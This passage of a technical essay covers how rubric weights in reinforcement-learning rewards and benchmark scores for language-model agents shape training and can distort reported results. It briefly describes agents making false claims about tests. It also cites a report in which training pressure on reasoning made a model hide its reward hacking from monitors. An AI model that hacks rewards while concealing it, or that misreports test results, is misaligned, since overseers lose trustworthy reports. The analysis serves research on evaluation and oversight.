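A new model trained with the finished rubric achieved only 5% of the full method's gain on the first benchmark and 21% on the second. It did no better than with the original rubric. The new model should have benefited more if adaptation had only produced a better description of a good answer. The researchers suggest that the order of updates matters, because requirements that deserve emphasis late in training may give a different signal at the start.

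That fits the premise, but the test can't isolate the effect of the weights. By the end of training, the method had revised the description or label of 45% of the HealthBench criteria, and the average description had grown from 40.8 to 46.3 words. The weights had changed by at most a fifth. Tripling the weight of critical criteria barely affected the medical model in the previous section, so the wording is the more likely cause of most of the difference. Training one model with the new weights and old wording, and another with the old weights and new wording, would separate the two effects.

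It is also unclear how much harm the old weights did, if any. Models retrained with the finished rubric scored 1.5 points lower on HealthBench-Hard than ordinary GRPO. They scored 0.8 points lower there than the frozen version of the full method, and only 0.2 lower on the X-rays. The comparison with the frozen version is fairer if the retrained models kept the evidence checks and the quiz, but the researchers don't say whether they did. With one run each, the results are better evidence that the benefit failed to transfer than that old weights do harm.

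Alternatively, a changing rubric may help simply because it changes. Random dropout improved results without any information about errors, perhaps because shifting the rewarded criteria keeps a policy from learning to rely on one shortcut. To check this, someone could record the sequence of rubrics from one run and use the same sequence to train a second model that makes different errors. If the second model did as well as the first, matching the weights to the errors would not explain the improvement.

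So the test modestly supports the claim that such weights become outdated. It supports the exception at least as strongly, because the best scores in the table came from a rubric that tracked the model's errors throughout training.

### Changing the criteria or the form of the reward

A persistent error may mean that the reward is missing something, and then changing the weights of the existing criteria is the wrong fix. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several fixes for a problem from the previous section, in which answers cover more points but also include more unnecessary and incorrect material. One fix had a language model raise the weights of criteria that require something unwanted to be absent. Another added two general criteria, necessity and factual correctness.

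Their own method, FORK, changes the form of the reward. It divides an answer into sentences and gives each criterion one credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the judge. Precision is the fraction of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Coverage is the usual weighted fraction of criteria met, and the reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. The harmonic mean limits how much a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 give a reward of 0.32, while 0.5 for both gives 0.5.

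| Reward, medical questions | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

Raising the weights was meant to shift the reward's priorities toward avoiding errors, but precision did not improve. On HealthBench, the reweighted model was preferred to the untrained one less often than the model trained on the ordinary sum was (6.3% against 7.1%). FORK shifts the priorities much further, using an explicit formula that is the same for every prompt and doesn't depend on how often the current model makes each error. Ryu and colleagues learned from earlier failures that precision was missing, but anyone could defend including it without mentioning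 those failures, which makes it a better-founded change than a weight justified only by an error count.

Two other methods change the criteria during training. *RARE* (2026) replaces a criterion that has stopped being informative with a check on some remaining difference in quality. The replacement has the same maximum number of points, so the written weights stay the same. The priorities can still change if points that used to depend on accuracy now depend on style.

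*AMARIS* (2026) lets diagnoses change both criteria and weights, except for a fixed core of criteria. It also limits the whole rubric to 5 positive points and 5 negative ones. If the core is worth 3 positive points, the adjustable criteria can hold at most 2, so the core keeps at least 60% of the positive weight whatever the latest diagnosis.

### Choosing hints, starting points and tasks

A diagnosis can also be used to choose what the model practices. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of attempts that missed it, which gives the points the group lost on that criterion, as in the weighted-sum identity. It adds the criteria with the most lost points to the prompt as hints for a second set of attempts. It then keeps the hinted attempts that score above the unhinted average on the full rubric, and trains the model to produce them without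 the hints. This training uses a separate term in the objective, which the researchers remove once the hints no longer give much advantage.

For the group of four refund attempts discussed earlier, the products are 1.2 for updating the record, 0.5 for the correct refund and 0.2 for privacy, so updating the record comes first. All four attempts failed to update it, so GRPO could learn nothing about that step at any weight, but a hint might produce a success to learn from. The reward's weights stay the same, so success on some dimensions can still make up for failure on another. A hinted attempt that pays the right refund and updates the record but leaks data would score 0.8 against the group's average of 0.525, so the software would keep it.

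Across eight benchmarks, the method beat ordinary rubric training by an average of 1.3 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model also gained 3.3 points on MedQA, a medical exam with fixed answers. Some of these gains may come from extra computation, since the method generates twice as many attempts while it uses hints.

In the clearest agent experiment, *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work in a command shell. They first ran it in 2,017 environments and collected 12,746 errors by having a stronger model flag and correct wrong steps. Eight recurring kinds of error made up 52.1% of them, and the most common was false claims about tests. Each training attempt then began just before one of these errors and earned a reward only if it passed the task's tests and avoided that particular error in its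 next five steps.

The diagnosis therefore changes both the starting points and the reward, and the researchers tested these changes separately. The scores below are for two sets of command-line tasks.

| Training on 189 environments | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Environments where the errors occurred | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| Same, starting just before an error | 45.3% | 18.0% |
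| Same, with the error check in the reward | 51.8% | 21.3% |

Compared with random environments, choosing environments and starting points without changing the reward gained 1.9 points on the first benchmark and 0.4 on the second. Adding the error check gained another 6.5 and 3.3. A rule that kept every diagnosis out of the reward would have prevented most of this agent's improvement. Tian and colleagues trained each version once and used the first benchmark to choose which checkpoint to report, so the second is a fairer measure.

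The check changes the reward's priorities, since an attempt that passes the tests can now earn nothing. But it works as a gate, so good results elsewhere can't make up for failing it. It is also easier to verify than a new weight. On starting points that the agent had not trained on, false claims about tests fell from 29.8% to 11.7%, as judged by a model that had helped find the original errors but played no part in the reward. The drawback was a sparser reward signal, with no attempt earning anything in 42.2% of groups, compared with 27.3% for training on random environments.

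*RISED* (Wang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the environments' own rewards unchanged. A judge tags each attempt with behaviors from a fixed list, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating a failed action. The software generates twice as many groups of attempts as it needs and keeps the half whose behaviors best represent the whole batch without repeating one another, so it selects for coverage and not for failure alone. When bad behaviors outnumber good ones in an environment, the most common bad ones become warnings in the next round of prompts.

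The good behaviors have a stronger effect. A second copy of the model receives them as advice, and an additional training term pulls the agent toward what the advised copy would do. This term adds a preference for the tagged behaviors, so the agent's priorities can change even when the reward doesn't. On three agent environments, the average pass rate was 5.8 to 6.9 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, but only 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than with the best alternative for each model.

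### A default with exceptions

These results rule out a complete ban, but they still allow a default that keeps weights from a failure analysis out of the reward unless the developer can justify including them.

The case for letting measured errors change the reward is strongest when people have ranked the requirements by severity before training and the updates can't overturn that ranking. A limit on the ratio between weights lets people check this in advance. With the limits in *MetaRubric*, for example, refund weights of 0.2 for completeness and 0.5 for safety would still discourage pasting the account log, even if updates moved the completeness weight to its maximum and the safety weight to its minimum. *Focal Reward* has no such limit, so it suits rubrics whose criteria matter about equally better than rubrics with a severity ranking. If the model must never trade a requirement away,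 that requirement belongs in a gate.

The errors should also come from the model in training, not an earlier version, and be measured again as the model changes. The developer shouldn't rely on the reward's judge to count them. *MetaRubric* uses GPT-5.4-mini for both jobs, in separate calls with different instructions. Errors that the judge can't recognize will therefore never gain weight, but errors it reports by mistake will. With at most 96 answers per stage, a stronger judge or a human check of a sample would be affordable.

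Before changing a weight, the developer should confirm that some attempts meet the criterion and that the judge scores those attempts as meeting it. If no attempt succeeds, a hint or a later starting point may help. If the judge gives credit for missing content, the criterion needs clearer wording.

Finally, the test of the trained model needs criteria and a judge that had no role in setting the weights. It should report separately on every dimension that lost weight, because getting worse on those dimensions could have raised the model's reward the most. The developer also needs a comparison run with fixed weights, and preferably several runs of each kind. Without the budget for that, it is safer to use the failure analysis to choose hints, starting points and tasks.

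## How mixing the two kinds of weight distorts reported results

A developer can keep every diagnostic weight out of the reward and still mislead readers by reporting the results with the wrong weights. When two systems have different strengths, the weights can determine which one looks better. Many rankings hardly depend on the weights, though, and in those cases the wrong weights do little harm.

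### Two agents that trade places

Let system A be the refund agent, with its usual pass rates of 0.80 for correctness, 0.60 for completeness and 0.90 for safety. System B has pass rates of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.75.

| Weights (correctness / completeness / safety) | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.767 | 0.767 | Tie |
| 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.755 | A, by 0.055 |
| 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.785 | B, by 0.065 |
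| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.755 | A, by 0.005 |

A's lead is the weighted sum of the differences between the pass rates:

lead = 0.10 × correctness weight − 0.25 × completeness weight + 0.15 × safety weight

If all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1 are equally likely, A scores higher than B in 55% of them and B scores higher in the other 45%. A headline that A beats B would mostly reflect an opinion about how much completeness matters.

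Readers can check how fragile a lead is by dividing it by the gap between the largest and smallest differences, here 0.15 − (−0.25) = 0.40. The result is the smallest amount of weight that has to move from one dimension to another to produce a tie. With the refund example's original weights, in the last row, moving 0.0125 from safety to completeness is enough. With the safety-heavy weights, in the second row, it takes 0.1375. Two reasonable designers could easily disagree by 0.0125, so the lead under the original weights deserves little confidence.

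If a system scores at least as well as its rival on every dimension, no set of non-negative weights can rank it below that rival. Rankings also tend to be stable when systems that score well on one dimension score well on the others, or when all systems score about the same on the dimension whose weight changes.

### Why Claw-Eval's rankings hardly moved

Ye and colleagues varied α, the weight on completing the task, from 0.5 to 1.0 and compared the models' rankings by average score. Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, stayed at 0.93 or above. The 14 models form 91 pairs, so at most about three pairs changed order.

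This is weaker evidence than it looks. Every attempt in the main runs gets full marks for robustness by default, so the average score becomes:

average score = α × average of (safety × completion) + (1 − α) × average of safety

Changing α can reverse the ranking of two models only if the one that completes less work also breaks fewer safety rules. Violations are rare, so the safety term is nearly the same for every model. If the researchers varied α on the main runs, they were unlikely to find a reversal.

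A check on runs with injected faults would be more informative, because models differ in how well they handle faults. Ye and colleagues made calls to the simulated services fail at rates of up to 60% and measured the share of tasks each model passed on all three attempts. That share fell nearly twice as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for GLM-5-Turbo.

The benchmark's overall result combines 161 general tasks with 38 professional dialogues and counts every task equally, which implicitly gives the general group 81% of the weight. Measured by the share of tasks passed on all three attempts, GPT-5.4 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, 60.3% to 57.8%. If the two groups had equal weight, Gemini would lead 60.9% to 60.4%.

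Partial credit can also reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, giving each model eight attempts per task. Failing a mandatory requirement sets an attempt's score to zero, while missing a lesser one lowers it by only a few points. On the 25 tasks that involve a conversation with a simulated manager, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than GPT-6.1 Sol (0.510 versus 0.439) but fewer perfect attempts (73 versus 85 out of 200).

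Gemini had 31 attempts with partial credit and Sol had three, with scores averaging about 0.93. Gemini ranks above Sol only if such an attempt counts for more than 0.43 of a perfect one. A bank that has to redo any imperfect work might reasonably set that value near zero. The differences between the models on these tasks were also statistically inconclusive, so the results don't establish which is better.

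### Gains measured on the weights used in training

The most predictable distortion comes from scoring a trained model with the same weights used in its training reward. This exaggerates the improvement, because training favors whatever changes raise the total under those weights. For example, pasting account logs raised the refund agent's score over four times as much under the weights based on its errors as under the original weights, and lowered it under the safety-heavy weights.

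The problem is worse in a comparison between two training methods. Suppose two copies of the same model are trained, one on weights w and the other on weights v, and each reaches the highest total that training could produce. Then neither copy can have a lower total than the other under the weights it was trained on. Real training runs fall short of the best possible total, so this is a strong tendency and not a guarantee.

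A reader should be suspicious when the evaluation formula matches the reward and the paper gives no pass rates for individual dimensions. Researchers can address this by reporting every dimension before and after training, along with a total whose weights they fixed before training began. Even that isn't enough if the rubric leaves out something important, as in the medical study where coverage rose while appropriateness fell, so the evaluation also needs held-out criteria.

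Changing the weights can't fix a diagnostic that training has penalized directly. Cheng's *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Mentions of reward hacking fell by 61%, so anyone who measured hacking by counting mentions would have reported a large improvement. But solution features associated with hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

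### Weights picked after the scores are in

Weights chosen after the results are known tend to favor the system the analyst hopes will win. Even an honest analyst may try several sensible weightings, find that one gives a clearer result, and then think of good reasons for choosing it.

Choosing weights after seeing the results can make one of two equally good agents look better. Suppose two agents each meet 80% of the criteria on each of three dimensions, and a benchmark has 50 tasks with one criterion per dimension. If the verdicts are independent, the measured difference between the agents on any one dimension has a standard error of 0.08. An analyst tries three weightings, each with 0.6 on a different dimension and 0.2 on the other two, and reports the one that most favors the first agent. That agent will appear to lead by 0.027 on average, whereas its average lead would be zero if the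 analyst had fixed any one of the three weightings in advance.

A total with unusual weights and no stated reason is a warning sign, and so is a new weighting that appears in the same paper as the system it favors. Researchers can prevent the problem by fixing the weights before the runs. If the runs are already done, they can report the totals under every weighting they tried and apply their preferred one to new tasks. A significance test on the original tasks doesn't solve the problem unless it accounts for the choice among weightings.

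Weights chosen after seeing the results are still useful for exploring them. For example, a developer might find that B wins whenever completeness has a weight above 0.375. But it is a mistake to present the comparison as a fair test of those weights.

### New weights that look like progress

When a benchmark changes its weights between versions, an agent's score can rise or fall without any change in the agent. The same change in weights can even look like both progress and decline. If the safety weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the agent still meets 90% of the safety criteria, the points it earns for safety rise from 0.18 to 0.45, and the points it loses rise from 0.02 to 0.05. Safety would then appear to improve greatly in a report on the agent's strengths and to decline in a report on its failures.

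A change in weights can also hide a real decline. Suppose an update leaves the refund agent's correctness at 0.80, raises completeness from 0.60 to 0.62 and lowers safety from 0.90 to 0.88. At the same time, the benchmark's weights change from 0.5/0.3/0.2 to 0.3/0.2/0.5. The published score goes from 0.76 to 0.804. Splitting this gain into two parts shows where it came from:

change in score = sum of (average weight × change in pass rate) + sum of (average pass rate × change in weight)

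The averages are over the old and new versions. The first part, from changes in the agent, is 0.25 × 0.02 − 0.35 × 0.02 = −0.002, and the second, from the new weights, is +0.046. The changes in the agent slightly lowered the score, so the new weights account for more than the whole gain.

The remedy is to score both versions of the agent under both sets of weights. Here, the update changes the score by +0.002 under the old weights and −0.006 under the new ones, so there is no clear improvement to report. This requires no new grading if the developer has kept the verdicts.

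Changing the weights is particularly misleading when a benchmark has a pass mark. In Claw-Eval, an attempt passes if it scores above 0.75. With α at 0.8, an attempt with no safety violations and full marks for robustness needs a completion score above 0.69. With α at 0.5, it would need only a score above 0.50. Rankings by average score could stay almost the same while many more attempts passed.

Rewording a rubric can have a similar effect, which a table of weights would not show. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave model judges the same records of agent behavior with a strict and a lenient version of a safety policy. Switching to the lenient version changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, and nearly all of those went from unsafe to safe. Judges should change their verdicts when the standard changes, but a developer who compared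 the two safety scores would be measuring the policy and not the agent. Even rewriting the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. Scores compared over time should therefore use the same rubric wording as well as the same weights.

### Diagnostic totals in place of the official score

A benchmark's official score follows a published formula. Developers often compute a second total to study their system's weaknesses, and that total can end up in a headline or be compared with other systems' official scores.

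Diagnostic weights proportional to a system's own error rates can never give a higher total than equal weights, because they put the most weight on the dimensions where the system does worst. Systems A and B both score 0.767 under equal weights. Under the diagnostic weights, A's total falls to 0.70, but B's falls only to 0.75 because its pass rates are more even. Someone who compared the diagnostic totals would conclude that B was better, despite the tie.

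Scoring both systems with weights based on one system's errors doesn't make the comparison fair. Weights based on A's errors put B ahead by 0.79 to 0.70, while weights based on B's errors put A ahead by 0.79 to 0.75. A developer who ranks both systems by weights based on a competitor's errors therefore gives their own system an advantage.

Leaving out a gate makes a score too high. Each single-turn task in Bank-World, where the agent works without further instructions from a user, requires both a correct main decision and the actions that follow from it. In 173 of 800 attempts, the agent reached an acceptable decision but did not complete the actions, so its official score was zero. The main decision carries at least 0.35 of the weight on every task, so a weighted sum without the gate would give each of those attempts at least 0.35 and raise the average by at least 0.076. This sum is useful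 for diagnosis because it separates an agent that decided correctly from one that got nothing right. But it should not be reported as the agent's benchmark score, because it gives credit for tasks the agent did not complete.

A reader can often spot the substitution by checking whether a paper's totals match the benchmark's published results for the same models. Authors can avoid it by running the official scoring code, reporting that result first, and giving any other total its own name and formula.

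### Choosing a checkpoint by its diagnostic score

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later choose one to release. If they choose using a diagnostic score, the weights in that score affect how the released model behaves, even though the training reward never included them.

Suppose A and B are two checkpoints from the same run. If researchers keep the checkpoint with the higher diagnostic score, and the diagnostic gives completeness a weight of 0.5, they will keep B, which is 15 percentage points less safe than A. They could truthfully report that the diagnostic was not part of the reward, and readers would probably take B's diagnostic score as independent evidence. Selection has less influence than training because it can only choose among behaviors that training has already produced, but with many checkpoints or runs to choose from, it can still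 favor the same trade-offs as a reward would.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also tends to overstate its performance, because the choice favors checkpoints that got lucky. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.031 above the true value on average. The bias is smaller but still present when the checkpoints tend to make the same errors on the same tasks.

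Developers need one set of tasks for choosing a checkpoint and another for reporting its score. They should choose by the official formula or by a rule fixed before training, such as taking the highest official score among checkpoints that meet a minimum safety rate. A paper should also report how many checkpoints and runs the developers compared. If it doesn't, and the result comes from an oddly specific training step, readers have reason to ask how many there were.

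### Publishing enough to recompute a score

Most of these problems are easy to find if a paper includes its scoring rules and the results for each criterion. Rupawalla lists every rubric weight in Bank-World, marks the mandatory requirements, and gives the exact formulas, including the rounding rule. Rupawalla reports that applying these rules to the recorded verdicts reproduces all 1,600 scores.

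A reader can use this information to reproduce a published score. In one task, the agent has to update an equipment loan and pay the suppliers. Two of Sol's eight attempts failed a mandatory requirement and scored zero. The other six failed the criterion on conduct, which has a weight of 0.07, and one of them also failed a criterion with a weight of 0.08. Five attempts therefore scored 0.93 and one scored 0.85. The average over all eight is 0.6875, which matches the published figure of 0.688.

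A reader can also apply different priorities. All the models usually failed on conduct because they overwrote a review note and lost the fact that supporting materials were already attached. A bank that can't accept lost records might treat this criterion as a gate. The average scores on the task would then change as follows:

| Model | Published score | Score with conduct as a gate |
|---|---|---|
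| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.939 | 0.125 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.688 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.571 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.116 | 0 |

A bank that relied on the published average might have considered Gemini almost ready for this work.

Outsiders probably can't recompute every score with other weights, because the paper gives results by task and counts of failed criteria but not the verdicts for each attempt. Rupawalla keeps the tasks, grading programs and full records private so that they don't end up in training data. That is a reasonable precaution, but a table of anonymous verdicts, with one row per attempt, would reveal little about the tasks and would let anyone test different weights.

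Bank-World also labels some checks as diagnostic, which means that the judge may use them as evidence but failing one doesn't automatically affect the score. The single-turn tasks have 44 of these, along with 607 automatic checks that can make a criterion fail. The paper identifies the diagnostic checks for each task, so readers can tell which measurements were part of the grade.

Publishing the formula can also expose its weaknesses. Rupawalla calculated the highest score that an agent could get by doing nothing. The gates held it to zero for 45 of the 50 tasks, but it was between 0.67 and 0.90 for the other five. These limits assume that the judge would accept every criterion left to it, so the real scores might be much lower. Designers can still use them to identify the five tasks that most need another gate.

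Reports should disclose the judge as openly as the weights. Rupawalla had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade all the attempts under the same scoring rules. In the original grading, Opus had the highest average score on the multi-turn tasks, at 0.538 against Gemini's 0.510. With Opus as the judge, Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566.

Weng and colleagues apply the idea of disclosure to the judges themselves. Their Judge Card reports a total reliability score alongside its three components:

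- **Excess flips**, the share of verdicts that change when the policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, minus the share that change when the identical prompt is run again.
- **Wrong-way flips**, the share of changes that go in the unexpected direction when the policy becomes more lenient.
- **Unreasonable flips**, the share of all changed verdicts that occur on clear-cut cases after a rewording that should have made no difference.

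The total is 1 minus a constant times the weighted sum of the components, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A reader who knows the constant can use the components to recalculate the total with other weights.

There are good reasons to change the weights. Excess flips have the largest weight, but even the highest reported rate, 9.1%, would add only 0.036 to the weighted sum. Unreasonable flips add more, between 0.054 and 0.129, because they made up 18% to 43% of changed verdicts among the four main judges. They are also measured as a share of changed verdicts rather than all verdicts, so a very stable judge can score badly on them. GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips when the researchers reworded the policy, yet 31% of its flips were unreasonable. Someone who cares mainly about how often verdicts change might prefer that judge to one with a higher total.

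The card also records the model version, the number of repeated runs, the date of the test and how the software reads the judge's answers, so that later users can tell whether the figures still apply.

### What a paper should state about its weights

A paper that reports a weighted score should state:

- The full formula, including every weight, gate and floor, and what happens to criteria that don't apply. If the benchmark combines groups of tasks, this includes the weight of each group.
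- What the weights are meant to measure, who chose them, and whether they had seen any of the results.
- Whether the same weights, criteria or judge played any part in the reward or in choosing a checkpoint. If the reward used different weights, the paper should list those too.
- The pass rate for each dimension, before and after any training, with the same criteria, wording and judge throughout.
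- The benchmark's official score, under that name, with any diagnostic total reported separately.
- How much weight would have to move between dimensions to reverse the main comparison.
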